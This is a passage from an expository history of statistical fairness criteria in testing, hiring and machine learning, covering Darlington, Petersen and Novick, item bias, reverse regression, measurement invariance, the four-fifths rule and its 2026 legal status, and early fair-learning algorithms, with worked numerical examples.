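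Hutchinson and Mitchell stress that the resemblance becomes an equivalence only if the variables are jointly normal. A group variable with two values can't be normal, but it is enough for score and outcome to be jointly normal within each group, with the same spreads and the same correlation in both groups. The groups can then differ only in their averages, so a condition on correlations constrains the whole distribution.

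Without that assumption, a zero correlation between group and score does not guarantee statistical parity. Suppose two groups both average 500 on a test, with standard deviations of 100 and 50. Group and score are uncorrelated, so Darlington's strictest definition is met. But if both distributions are normal, a cutoff of 600 selects about 16% of the first group and 2% of the second.

Under this assumption, Darlington's algebra contains a version of the modern result that sufficiency, error-rate parity and statistical parity conflict. It doesn't cover yes-or-no outcomes or groups whose scores vary by different amounts.

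Darlington endorsed none of the four definitions and proposed replacing "cultural fairness" with "cultural optimality", under which an institution first decides explicitly how much predicted performance it will give up to admit more people from some group. If it regards a minority applicant with performance Y as equally desirable as a majority applicant with performance Y + k, it should select on predictions of Y − kG, where G is 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority. With k = 0 this is ordinary selection by predicted performance. In Cole's one-line case, setting k to half a standard deviation cancels the gap in performance exactly, and the college admits 20% of each group. Cole thought the approach had limited uses because it builds in favouritism from the start and institutions using it might overlook whether the people they select will succeed.

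### Petersen and Novick: every model has a converse

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to fair selection. In the long lead article, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick examined the existing models and asked what happens if one applies the same reasoning to rejection and failure. If applicants who would succeed deserve equal chances of selection, it seems just as reasonable that applicants who would fail should have equal chances of rejection. They paired each model with its converse in this way. Rule 1 gives these results:

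| Model and its converse | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cole: share selected among those who would succeed | 80% | 80% |
| Converse: share rejected among those who would fail | 80% | 80% |
| Linn: share who would succeed among those selected | 80% | 50% |
| Converse: share who would fail among those rejected | 80% | 94% |
| Thorndike: selected ÷ successful | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Converse: rejected ÷ unsuccessful | 1.0 | 0.85 |

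Cole's model together with its converse is what we now call error-rate parity for decisions, and Linn's together with its converse is sufficiency for decisions. Petersen and Novick stated both criteria about 40 years before computer scientists began arguing over them.

They showed that Thorndike's model and its converse can hold together only in special circumstances. Let p be a group's base rate, and suppose the selection rate is c × p and the rejection rate is d × (1 − p), with the same c and d in every group. The two rates must add up to 1, so

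d + (c − d)p = 1

If the base rates differ, this can be true for both groups only when c = d = 1, meaning that the number of people selected from each group equals the number in that group who would succeed. The proposal to match the pass mark to the number of places avoids the problem by making the total number selected equal to the total number who would succeed. Satisfying Thorndike's model then forces the ratio to 1 in every group, and the converse follows. The note calls the problem the "Petersen-Novick paradox".

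Petersen and Novick also rejected the other two pairs, because they thought these required unusual circumstances too. They claimed that Cole's model and its converse can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell found a flaw in this part of the argument. Rule 1 is a counterexample, since its base rates are 50% and 20%.

Linn's pair can also hold with those base rates. Suppose an employer selects 600 people from group 1, of whom 480 would succeed, and 200 from group 2, of whom 160 would succeed. The PPV is 80% in both groups. Of the people it rejects, 20 out of 400 in group 1 and 40 out of 800 in group 2 would have succeeded, which is 5% in both. Petersen and Novick had better reason to think that such cases are unusual, because an employer with a given test and a fixed number of vacancies would be lucky to find cutoffs that satisfy a model and its converse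 exactly.

They also argued that parity models can legitimise the discrimination they are meant to correct. Cole's own calculations illustrate how this might happen, because her model and Thorndike's favoured the majority when she swapped the minority and majority data in her cases. The formulas depend on a group's scores and success rate, and contain no information about which group has suffered discrimination.

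### Expected utility as a replacement

Petersen and Novick wanted selection to maximize expected utility rather than aim for parity between groups. Petersen developed the idea in a separate article the same year, *An Expected Utility Model for "Optimal" Selection* (1976). In this model, the institution assigns a value to each possible result, such as selecting someone who succeeds or rejecting someone who would have succeeded. It then makes the decision with the highest average value, given each applicant's chance of success.

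If a good hire is worth one unit, a bad hire minus one and a rejection zero, the employer should hire anyone whose chance of success is above one half. Now suppose society values a successful hire from a disadvantaged group twice as much. Hiring a member of that group whose chance of success is q has an expected value of 2q − (1 − q), so the employer should hire anyone in it with a chance above one third.

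This avoids the trouble with converses, because a single calculation accounts for all four cells of the confusion table. It also lets an institution openly favour a disadvantaged group. Novick and Petersen wrote of the "high social utility in equalizing opportunity and reducing disadvantage", and complained that fairness criteria obscured the real problem of finding a rational basis for compensating people who had been disadvantaged.

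The values are hard to choose because an employer, a rejected applicant and a civil rights agency may all want different ones, and mathematics can't settle who is right. In the same journal issue, Richard Sawyer and Nancy and James Cole found the familiar conflict inside the utility framework: procedures that maximize the number of successes do not give equal opportunity to those who would succeed. Still, an explicit set of values is easier to argue about than a formula that hides them. Linn made much the same point in 1976, writing that all the models contained implicit values and that people needed to deal with them openly. Hunter and Schmidt connected the competing definitions to different ethical positions that year.

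### Why the work faded after 1976

According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on mathematical definitions of fair selection seems to have stopped soon after the special issue. They think the field had become too absorbed in identifying fairness unambiguously and had lost touch with what courts, politicians and the public needed. The models gave conflicting answers, and the researchers had no agreed way to choose between them.

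In a 2001 article, Cole and Michael Zieky called the results of this work "ultimately disappointing". Three decades of research had produced no generally accepted method for deciding whether a test was fair, and the profession's views of fairness often differed from the public's. Their judgement seems right about the search for a single definition. But Darlington had proved in 1971, before Cole published her own model, that the leading definitions could not agree on any realistic test when group and outcome were correlated, so more statistical work was unlikely to reconcile them.

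Some work on fairness continued among people who had to use tests. Federal guidelines issued in 1978 required employers to show that a test was fair when this was feasible, but described fairness as still a "developing concept". To find out which model the Federal Aviation Administration should use, Lewis simulated 100 samples of 1,000 applicants and randomly labelled 100 people in each sample as the minority. She then calculated the quantities in Thorndike's, Cole's and Linn's models under 18 combinations of selection rate, success rate and test accuracy.

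The ratio of the majority's figure to the minority's averaged about 1.00 for every model, as expected with random labels. But by chance it sometimes rose as high as 1.15 for Thorndike's model and 1.20 for the other two, so an employer with only 100 minority applicants could easily mistake noise for unfairness. Lewis found no compelling statistical reason to prefer any of the models and concluded that the choice had to be subjective. Her simulation could not have revealed the conflict between the models, because she drew both groups from the same population and their base rates differed only by chance.

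## Predicting outcome from score or score from outcome: item bias, pay studies and measurement, 1976 to 2010

Research on fair selection had nearly stopped by 1977, but other researchers kept running into the conflict that Darlington had expressed in correlations. Cleary had asked whether people with the same score go on to have the same outcomes, but one can also ask whether people with the same outcome had received the same scores. Specialists in pay discrimination and in psychological measurement each discovered for themselves that these questions can have different answers.

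### Two lines through the same data

Suppose scores and outcomes follow a normal distribution in each of two groups, each with a standard deviation of one, and have a correlation of 0.5. Group 1's average outcome is one unit above group 2's. Within each group, people one unit above average on one measure are, on average, half a unit above average on the other. The line that predicts outcome from score therefore has a slope of 0.5, and so does the line that predicts score from outcome.

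If the same line predicts outcome from score in both groups, group 1's average score must be 2 units higher, because the groups' average outcomes differ by 1 unit and each unit of score adds only half a unit to the predicted outcome. This test satisfies Cleary's definition. But when two people from different groups have the same outcome, the person from group 1 has an expected score 1.5 units higher. Her outcome is one unit lower relative to her group's average than the other person's is, which reduces the 2-unit gap in expected score by only half a unit.

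If the groups instead share the line that predicts score from outcome, their average scores differ by only 0.5 units, and people with equal outcomes get equal scores on average. When two people have the same score, the one from group 1 is half a unit lower relative to her group's average than the other person is relative to theirs. This lowers her expected outcome by 0.25 units, but her group's average outcome is 1 unit higher, so her expected outcome is still 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 units higher than the other person's.

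| Gap in average scores | Outcome gap between people with equal scores | Score gap between people with equal outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 |

All the gaps in the table favour group 1. In the middle row, two researchers can analyse the same data correctly and reach opposite conclusions. One compares people with equal scores, finds that the test overpredicts group 2's outcomes, and may conclude that it is biased in favour of group 2. The other compares people with equal outcomes, finds that group 2 gets lower scores, and may conclude that the test is biased against group 2.

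Darlington's formulas imply that only a perfect test could meet both conditions here. Hutchinson and Mitchell mistakenly write in a footnote that the two regressions coincide once the variables are standardized. Standardizing gives the lines equal slopes, but they remain different lines.

### Comparing people of equal ability, question by question

While the selection models were losing favor, test makers developed a way to look for bias in individual questions, which they call items. In 1979 Janice Scheuneman defined a question as unbiased if people with the same ability in the area being tested have the same probability of answering it correctly, whatever their group. Questions that violate this condition show differential item functioning (DIF). A gap between groups in the share of right answers does not by itself show bias, just as a gap in average scores does not.

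Nobody can observe ability directly, so researchers usually match people on their total test score. Matching on the score made the work much easier than studies like Cleary's, which used college grades, because the test maker controls the test score, while grades depend on many things besides ability.

The best-known method is the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, which Paul Holland and Dorothy Thayer adapted from medical statistics in 1988. The researcher sorts people by total score and, at each score, compares the groups' odds of answering a question correctly. Suppose 80% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 get the question right among people who score 30 out of 40. The odds are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so the odds ratio is about 2.7. The procedure combines the ratios from all score levels into one weighted average, which should be close to 1 for an unbiased question.

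A question can favour group 1 among low scorers and group 2 among high scorers, and averaging across scores can hide this. In 1990 Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers proposed using logistic regression, which can detect the pattern because it lets the effect of group vary with the total score. Other methods estimate each person's ability with a statistical model, then compare how the chance of a right answer rises with ability in each group.

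Because DIF analysis matches people on their total score, it can find questions that are out of line with the rest of the test, but it can't find a disadvantage that affects all of them equally. Everyone in the example has 30 right answers out of 40, so both groups average 75% across all the questions. If group 2 does worse than group 1 on some questions, it must do better on others. If unfamiliar language lowers a candidate's score by four marks spread evenly over the test, she will be matched with less able people and the bias won't show up. A few badly biased questions can also make unbiased ones look biased in the opposite direction.

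More elaborate models don't fully avoid this problem. Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019) note in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study* that such studies assume at least one measure works the same way in every group.

DIF is only a reason to look at a question more closely, and test makers try to find the cause before deciding whether to drop it. A geometry question, for example, may show DIF because one group's schools spent less time on geometry, yet still belong in a mathematics exam.

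In 2019, Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no counterpart to DIF in machine learning, and they suggested testing a model's inputs in a similar way. For a loan model, one could compare incomes across groups among applicants with the same predicted chance of repaying.

### Reverse regression in pay discrimination cases

Economists usually test for pay discrimination by regressing pay on qualifications and sex. If men earn more than women with the same qualifications, they take the difference as an estimate of discrimination. Around 1980 several researchers proposed "reverse regression", which predicts qualifications from pay and sex. If an employer discriminates against women, women should be better qualified than men with the same pay.

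The two methods often disagreed, and *Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination* (Goldberger, 1984) collected examples. In US census data for 1959, the median income among men who had finished high school was $5,529 for white men and $3,735 for non-white men. But among men earning $4,000 to $5,000, the median schooling was 10.5 years for white men and 9.3 for non-white men. At the University of Illinois, male faculty members earned about $2,000 more than women with the same number of publications, yet women published about two fewer articles every five years than men with the same salary. The direct comparisons suggest discrimination against non-white men and against women, while the reverse comparisons suggest discrimination in their favour.

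Conway and Roberts (1983) brought reverse regression to wider attention in *Reverse Regression, Fairness, and Employment Discrimination*, using data from a Chicago bank. The bank's estimated overpayment of men was about 16% by direct regression and about 3% by reverse regression. Goldberger remarked that the method obviously appealed to employers facing lawsuits, some of whom were already using it.

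Supporters of reverse regression argued that a statistician sees only some of what an employer knows about a worker. If recorded qualifications are a noisy measure of productivity, and men are more productive on average, direct regression will attribute part of the productivity gap to discrimination. This objection to direct regression is fair, but Goldberger showed that it doesn't justify reverse regression in general.

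The normal-distribution example makes the difficulty clear. Let men's average pay be one unit above women's and their average recorded qualifications half a unit above, with a correlation of 0.5 within each sex. Men then earn 0.75 units more than equally qualified women, but men and women with equal pay are equally qualified. At least two explanations fit:

- The employer pays everyone exactly according to productivity, and the recorded qualifications are a noisy indicator of it. There is no discrimination, and reverse regression gives the right answer.
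- The employer bases pay on the recorded qualifications and on other relevant information that is unrelated to sex, then adds 0.75 units for men. The whole difference is discrimination, and direct regression gives the right answer.

Both explanations imply the same joint distribution of pay, qualifications and sex, so researchers could not tell them apart with any amount of such data.

Data on several qualifications can help test the first explanation. Goldberger proved that if the qualifications are all indicators of productivity, as that explanation assumes, a separate reverse regression for each must give the same estimate of discrimination, apart from sampling error. The bank's data passed this test, with a combined estimate of about 2%, but this is weak support because only 37 of the employees were women. Data on 4,542 people in a national survey failed the test overwhelmingly, for both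 sex and race.

Goldberger also considered a third possibility, in which each recorded qualification is a noisy version of a true one and the true ones determine productivity. Neither regression is reliable in this case, and the true amount of discrimination can fall outside the range between the two estimates, where some economists had hoped it would lie. In one of his numerical examples, the true pay premium is 1, but direct regression gives 2.33 and reverse regression gives 1.27.

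He concluded that nobody should take reverse regression seriously without the test he had proposed. He set aside Conway and Roberts's separate argument that comparing the qualifications of equally paid people is ethically worthwhile whatever the statistical model. Dempster (1988), in *Employment Discrimination and Statistical Science*, argued that any estimate of discrimination needs adjusting with knowledge from outside the data, and criticized econometric analyses that suggested otherwise. He was clearly right about data like those in the example, because one would have to find out how the employer set pay.

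### Measuring equally well and predicting equally well

In psychological measurement, the same problem appeared as a conflict between two definitions of an unbiased test. Under predictive invariance, which is essentially Cleary's definition, the regression of outcome on score is the same in every group. Measurement invariance instead concerns the trait that the test is supposed to measure, such as mathematical ability. It requires people with the same amount of the trait to have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group:

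P(S | trait, G) = P(S | trait)

DIF analysis applies this idea to single questions. According to *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008), many psychologists seem to have thought the two definitions were nearly the same, and some cited equal regression lines as evidence that a test measured groups equally well.

Roger Millsap proved in 1997 that a test generally can't satisfy both, and he returned to the subject in 2007 because the result had had little influence on practice. He worked with the single-factor model, in which one trait accounts for the relationship between the test and the outcome, and both depend on it linearly:

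S = a + b × trait + error

Measurement invariance then means that a, b and the error variance are the same in every group. If the groups differ in their average trait and the test is imperfect, the regressions of outcome on score will differ, except in unusual cases.

The reason is regression to the mean. Suppose the trait has the same spread in both groups, and let the test's reliability be the share of the variance in scores within a group that comes from the trait. The best estimate of a person's trait is a weighted average of the value her score suggests and her group's average. The weight on the score equals the reliability. At the same score, people from the two groups therefore differ in their expected trait by

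(1 − reliability) × the gap in the average trait

If the outcome measure is also unbiased, the same fraction of the gap in average outcomes remains among people with equal scores. That fraction is a tenth when the reliability is 0.9 and three tenths when it is 0.7. If the outcome is the trait itself, a correlation of 0.5 between score and outcome means a reliability of 0.25, which gives the 0.75 in the table.

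An unbiased test can therefore overpredict the grades of the group with the lower average. Millsap's *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) gives two theorems about when this happens. Measurement error could explain part of the SAT's overprediction of Black students' grades, if there is a real gap in whatever the test measures. The test could even be biased against Black students and still overpredict their grades, as might be the case in the middle row of the table.

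Culpepper and colleagues, including Millsap, found some evidence of this. Using data on students who enrolled at 176 colleges between 2006 and 2008, they estimated a common factor behind SAT scores and high-school grades. They rejected measurement invariance for the mathematics section in 74.5% of the comparisons between Black and white students. At the same level of the common factor, Black students scored on average nearly a third of a standard deviation lower in mathematics than white students. The writing section showed no such difference. These estimates depend on having at least one unbiased measure for comparison, so they are much less secure than a finding about observed grades.

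Borsboom and colleagues think psychologists should choose measurement invariance. Their best argument is that if two groups differ in a trait, the same score on an imperfect test can predict the same outcome in both only if equally able people from the two groups get different scores. Adding questions biased against the lower-scoring group could make some tests satisfy Cleary's definition. They also note that predictive invariance depends on which outcome a researcher picks and when it is measured. However, a college can check predictions against grades, while it can only infer the trait from a model.

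### Equal measurement and unequal error rates

Borsboom and colleagues then asked what happens when an institution uses a measurement-invariant test to select people. They called a person suitable if her trait is above some threshold, and had the institution accept everyone who scores above a common cutoff. They assumed that trait and score are jointly normal, with the same spread in both groups but different averages.

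Equally able people then have equal chances of acceptance, but error rates still differ between groups. The group with the higher average has a higher TPR and PPV, but also a higher FPR, and a larger share of its rejected members are suitable.

A small example from their article shows why the TPR can differ between groups. All candidates are suitable, but some are one unit above the threshold and others are two. The test wrongly rejects 16% of those at one unit and 2% of those at two units, regardless of group. If 80% of the lower group and 20% of the higher group are at one unit, the test rejects about 13% of the lower group and 5% of the higher group. The rates differ because suitable members of the lower group are more often close to the threshold, where mistakes are more common.

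To see how large the differences might be, they simulated two equally large groups whose averages were one standard deviation apart, and an institution that accepted the top 5% or 25% of the two groups combined. The TPRs differed by 5 to 10 percentage points, and with less reliable tests the PPVs differed by as much as 20 points. The reliability of SAT scores is quite high in the general population, often above 0.9, but it is lower among students who apply to the same college because they tend to have similar abilities.

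Using group membership to estimate each applicant's trait would make selection more accurate, but it amounts to setting different cutoffs for different groups. The statistician Howard Wainer told them that this was acceptable in a medical diagnosis but not in a contest for places, and they tended to agree. They suggested giving extra questions to everyone who scores near the cutoff, which would reduce the differences in error rates but not remove them.

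In *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, Heesen and Romeijn (2022) corrected an inequality that the 2008 article had printed backwards for groups with different spreads. They also showed that the result holds without normal distributions or a linear test, as long as the chance of acceptance rises with the trait and the trait's distribution has the same shape in both groups. That shape can come from a broad family that includes the normal, uniform and exponential distributions. For groups with equal spreads, the only exception is that the TPRs or the FPRs can be equal if the relevant tail of the distribution is exponential.

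They observed that from 2016 onwards computer scientists had found a similar conflict, presumably independently, in theorems about yes-or-no outcomes. Those theorems allow a rule to have equal error rates when base rates differ, as rule 1 does in the hiring example. Measurement invariance is a stronger assumption, and under the assumptions of Borsboom and colleagues it excludes rule 1. If "would succeed" means having enough of a normally distributed trait, no unbiased but imperfect test with a single cutoff could produce a TPR of 80% in both groups.

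## Equal selection rates: from the four-fifths rule to the first fair learning algorithms

For decisions, statistical parity means equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | G = 1) = P(D = 1 | G = 2)

An employer can check whether selection rates are equal from its own records, without trusting that supervisors rate everyone fairly. This helps explain why American regulators used selection rates much more than the test researchers of the 1970s did.

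One can measure a departure from parity as a difference or a ratio. Rule 1, the hiring rule with equal error rates, selects 50% of group 1 and 32% of group 2. The difference is 18 percentage points and the ratio is 0.32 ÷ 0.50 = 0.64. The same difference can correspond to very different ratios. Selection rates of 5% and 2% differ by three points, as do rates of 95% and 92%, but the ratio is 0.4 in the first case and 0.97 in the second. The ratio also depends on whether one counts selections or rejections. In the second case the rejection rates are 5% and 8%, so the second group's rate is 1.6 times the first's.

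### The four-fifths rule

In 1971 the US Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power* that a hiring requirement can violate Title VII even if the employer did not mean to discriminate. Under this doctrine, which lawyers call disparate impact, a requirement is unlawful if it excludes one race disproportionately and the employer cannot show that it is related to the job.

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, set a numerical threshold for "disproportionately". If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate of the most-selected group, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. Rule 1 selects 500 of the 1,000 applicants in group 1 but only 320 from group 2, so the ratio of the selection rates is 0.64 and the rule falls below the threshold of 0.8. To meet it, rule 1 would have to select at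 least 400 from group 2.

An employer that fails the four-fifths rule can still keep its test if it shows that the test is valid for the job. The rule therefore helps an agency decide when to ask for a justification, and was never meant to define fairness. This seems a sensible way to use selection rates.

A fixed ratio does not account for the number of applicants. If an employer hires 10 of 20 applicants from one group and 7 of 20 from another, the ratio is 0.7, but the gap could easily be due to chance. If it hires 500 of 1,000 and 450 of 1,000, the ratio is 0.9, which passes the four-fifths rule, although chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 40. Under the guidelines, agencies can disregard a low ratio based on small numbers and can act on a higher one if the difference is statistically and practically significant.

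### Scoring applicants within their own group

The simplest way to equalize selection rates is to rank applicants only against members of their own group. From 1981 the US Employment Service, which refers job seekers to employers through state offices, promoted this method for its General Aptitude Test Battery. The offices converted each applicant's raw score into a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or everyone else) and reported that percentile to employers. An employer who selected everyone above the 80th percentile would therefore select the top 20% of each group.

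The adjustment can be large. If scores are normally distributed and two groups' averages are one standard deviation apart, a raw score at the 50th percentile of the higher-scoring group is at the 84th percentile of the other.

The Justice Department objected in 1986 that this was racial discrimination, and the government asked the National Research Council, part of the US national academies, to study the test. The council reported in 1989 that the test's correlation with job performance was modest, about 0.3. It also found that a single prediction formula would not generally be biased against Black applicants, so the test roughly met Cleary's standard. It still recommended continuing the score adjustments, because using raw scores would screen out a larger share of the capable workers in the lower-scoring groups.

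This is essentially Cole's 1973 argument, and it is strongest when a test predicts badly. With a correlation of only 0.3, giving equally good workers equal scores on average would require removing nearly all of the score gap.

Congress rejected the method in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids adjusting the scores of employment tests, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban covers the kind of separate cutoffs that Einhorn and Bass, Thorndike and Cole had proposed. But in the same Act Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII. An employer whose test produces unequal selection rates may therefore have to justify them, but it cannot equalize them by changing the scores. It has to show that the test is related to the job or look for a different test.

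### Selection rates in US law in 2026

Since 2025 the federal government has been withdrawing from this approach. In April of that year President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether the commission's disparate-impact rules were constitutional. On June 9, 2026, the office answered that they were not, and that the Uniform Guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII" (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026).

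The office objects that employers who fear liability for unequal rates will make decisions based on race to avoid it. According to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), the office would limit liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Employers could presume that aptitude tests are job-related. Challengers would have to prove that the test itself caused the gap and offer an alternative that serves the employer equally well. Under this reading, a selection-rate ratio of 0.64 would do little to help a rejected applicant.

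Former leaders of the enforcement agencies disagree. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has for years treated the law's bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible. They also criticize the office for relying on a concurring opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

Federal agencies are moving to withdraw the guidelines. The federal government's personnel office removed references to them from its hiring regulations, effective July 31. The law firm NT Lakis expects this change to have limited practical effect on private employers. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposed rescission had gone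 to the White House for review.

However, neither the legal opinion nor a rescission can repeal the 1991 statute. Workers can still sue over disparate impact, and courts can still compare selection rates, but a federal agency is now much less likely to support a worker's case.

### Looking for discrimination in data, then removing it

Computer scientists began working on selection rates in the late 2000s. By then, banks and other companies were using data mining, the automated search for patterns in large datasets, to make decisions about people. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, credit Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini with first proposing, in 2008, to use data mining to look for unfair decisions.

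Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini searched records for discriminatory rules. Suppose a bank refuses 20% of the people who want a loan for a used car, but 50% of the women among them. Adding "woman" to the rule "used car, therefore refuse" makes a refusal 2.5 times as likely. If this ratio, the "extended lift", exceeds a chosen limit, the rule counts as discriminatory. This test resembles the four-fifths rule but applies to narrow contexts, so it can find unequal treatment that averages out over the whole bank. With outside information such as census data, the method can also find discriminatory rules that never mention a protected group, such as refusing people from a district where most residents belong to one.

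In 2009, Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders moved from detection to correction. Their method changes the labels in the training data, the recorded outcomes from which a model learns. Suppose the records label 500 of 1,000 people in group 1 as positive and 200 of 1,000 in group 2. An ordinary model first ranks everyone by how likely a positive label is. The method then changes the most doubtful labels, making the 150 highest-ranked negatives in group 2 positive and the 150 lowest-ranked positives in group 1 negative. Each group now has 350 positives, and the total is still 700. A new model learns from the altered records.

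A less intrusive variant keeps the labels and changes the weight of each record. In this example, a positive record from group 2 would have a weight of 350 ÷ 200 = 1.75, and one from group 1 a weight of 350 ÷ 500 = 0.7.

In later work, Kamiran and Calders explain that they are concerned with discriminatory training data. If a prejudiced manager produced the labels, changing them may bring the records closer to the truth, but if the labels are accurate, the method trains a model on errors.

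### Calders and Verwer's two-model algorithm

In 2010 Calders and Sicco Verwer published three ways to remove discrimination from naive Bayes, a simple and popular model. Naive Bayes starts from the overall odds of a positive outcome and multiplies them by a factor for each of a person's features, as if the features were unrelated once the outcome is known. The first method adjusts the probability of a positive decision for each group. The second trains a separate model for each group and then balances the two. The third treats the unbiased label as a hidden variable and tries to infer it.

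They tested these methods on US census records, with income above $50,000 as the positive outcome and sex as the group. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) describe the results for ordinary naive Bayes in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*. In the data, about 30% of men and 11% of women had high incomes, a gap of 19 points. In the model's predictions, the gap grew to about 34 points. It was still 28 points when the researchers removed sex from the inputs, because other features carry information about sex.

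The second method did best. It works as follows, for an illustrative dataset of 2,000 men, 600 of them with high incomes, and 1,000 women, 110 of them with high incomes:

1. Train one naive Bayes model on the men and another on the women.
2. Classify everyone with the model for their sex, and subtract the share of women with a positive prediction from the share of men. Stop if the result is zero or less.
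3. Count the positive predictions. If there are fewer than 710, the true number of high earners, raise the recorded number of high-earning women by 1% of the number of low-earning men. This is 14, so the women's count goes from 110 to 124 and the number of low-earning women falls from 890 to 876.
4. If there are 710 or more, lower the recorded number of high-earning men by 1% of the number of high-earning women. This is 1.1, so the men's count goes from 600 to 598.9 and the number of low-earning men rises to 1,401.1.
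5. Recalculate each sex's starting odds from the new counts and return to step 2.

The choice between steps 3 and 4 keeps the total number of positive predictions roughly right while the gap closes.

Kamishima and colleagues ran the algorithm again for their 2017 article and got these results on the US data and on a Dutch census dataset, where the outcome was having a high-income occupation. The two ordinary models did not use sex as an input.

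| Model | US accuracy | US gap, men minus women | Dutch accuracy | Dutch gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary naive Bayes | 82.0% | 34.8 points | 78.7% | 15.9 points |
| Calders and Verwer's two models | 82.5% | 0.0 | 75.7% | −0.3 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 86.2% | 17.2 points | 81.9% | 17.1 points |

On the US data, the algorithm that enforces parity is more accurate than ordinary naive Bayes, but ordinary naive Bayes is a weak baseline. It predicted high incomes for 32% of people when only about 24% had them, an error the algorithm also happens to correct. The algorithm is less accurate than ordinary logistic regression, by nearly 4 percentage points on the US data and about 6 on the Dutch data. A model that predicted a low income for everyone in the US data would satisfy parity perfectly and be right about 76% of the time.

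If the labels are unfair, accuracy on them is the wrong measure. Nobody can observe fair labels in real data, so Kamishima and colleagues simulated them. They generated 100 pairs of datasets of 10,000 people in which the fair label was unrelated to group, and trained the models on a second label that depended partly on features linked to group. Ordinary naive Bayes matched 96.5% of the unfair labels and 89.1% of the fair ones. The two-model method matched 90.8% of the unfair labels and 93.2% of the fair ones. This shows that the method can recover fair labels from biased ones if the fair labels satisfy parity. People usually disagree about whether they do in a real case.

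The algorithm also resembles the old selection models, because it changes only the starting odds for each sex. Raising the women's count from 110 to 124 multiplies every woman's odds by about 1.15, so the women stay in the same order and a few more of them cross the threshold. This has the same effect as lowering the cutoff for women. An American employer that used this method to score a hiring test would probably violate the 1991 ban.

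### Equal rates with the wrong people

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, argued that statistical parity is too weak to define fairness because it restricts how many people a decision maker selects from each group but not which ones. In the hiring example, the employer could use rule 1 to select 500 applicants from group 1, 400 of whom would succeed, and then select 500 of the 800 applicants from group 2 who would fail. Both selection rates would be 50%. The employer could later cite the poor record of its hires from group 2 as a reason to stop hiring from that group, which Dwork and colleagues call a self-fulfilling prophecy.

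They admit that this would be senseless, but they had heard of a milder form at some firms where auditors check that enough minority candidates get interviews. These firms take less care to invite the minority candidates who could compete for the job.

Parity can also produce bad choices without malice. Suppose the most talented students in one group go into engineering, while those in the other go into finance. A firm that selects finance graduates from both groups at equal rates will miss the best people in the first group because it ignores group membership.

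Statistical parity also allows a selector to use different standards in each group. An advertiser can show an advertisement equally often to both groups while choosing people who are likely to want the product in one group and people who are unlikely to want it in the other. When base rates differ, statistical parity conflicts with most of the other group criteria, but these objections don't depend on that conflict.

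### Similar people, similar chances

Dwork and colleagues proposed comparing individuals instead of groups. People who are similar for the purpose of a decision, they argued, should have similar chances of each result. Guion had proposed a similar definition in 1966, under which equally promising applicants must have equal chances of being hired.

To state the principle formally, let d(x, y) be the distance between two people, from 0 for people who are alike in every relevant way to 1 for people who are completely different. Let M(x) be the probabilities of the possible decisions about person x, and let D measure how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A rule is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

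D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. If two applicants are at distance 0.1 and one has a 60% chance of being hired, the other's chance must be between 50% and 70%.

An ordinary cutoff usually breaks this condition. With a pass mark of 60, an applicant with 59 points has no chance of admission and one with 60 is certain to get in. If a gap of 20 points counts as distance 1, an individually fair rule has to raise the chance of admission gradually over at least 20 points, so it must hold a lottery for the applicants in between.

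Many rules satisfy the condition, including one that gives everyone the same chance. Dwork and colleagues let the decision maker choose the one that best serves its interests. If the decision maker assigns a loss to each possible decision about each person, finding the rule with the lowest expected loss is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

### When individual fairness produces parity

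Individual fairness implies parity when the groups contain similar people. Dwork and colleagues made this exact with the earthmover distance, which is the smallest average distance that people in one group would have to move for their mix to match the other group's. If no two people are more than 1 apart, this distance equals the largest gap in selection rates that any individually fair rule can produce.

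Suppose the only relevant difference between applicants is whether they would succeed, and the distance between those who would and those who would not is 0.6. In group 1, 50% would succeed, and in group 2, 20% would. Making the mixes equal means moving 30% of a group by 0.6, so the earthmover distance is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. No individually fair rule can therefore produce a gap in selection rates above 18 percentage points. Rule 1 produces exactly that gap if we treat it as a lottery that gives applicants who would succeed an 80% chance and the others a 20% chance. If both groups had the same mix, the earthmover distance would be zero and every individually fair rule would satisfy parity.

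When the groups are far apart, individual fairness may not protect the smaller one. Dwork and colleagues imagine a protected group that makes up 10% of the population. A credit measure puts 90% of the group in a low category, along with an equal number of other people, or 10% of everyone else. A hostile lender could treat everyone in the low category alike, by showing them all an offensive advertisement, and still drive away most of the protected group while losing few other customers.

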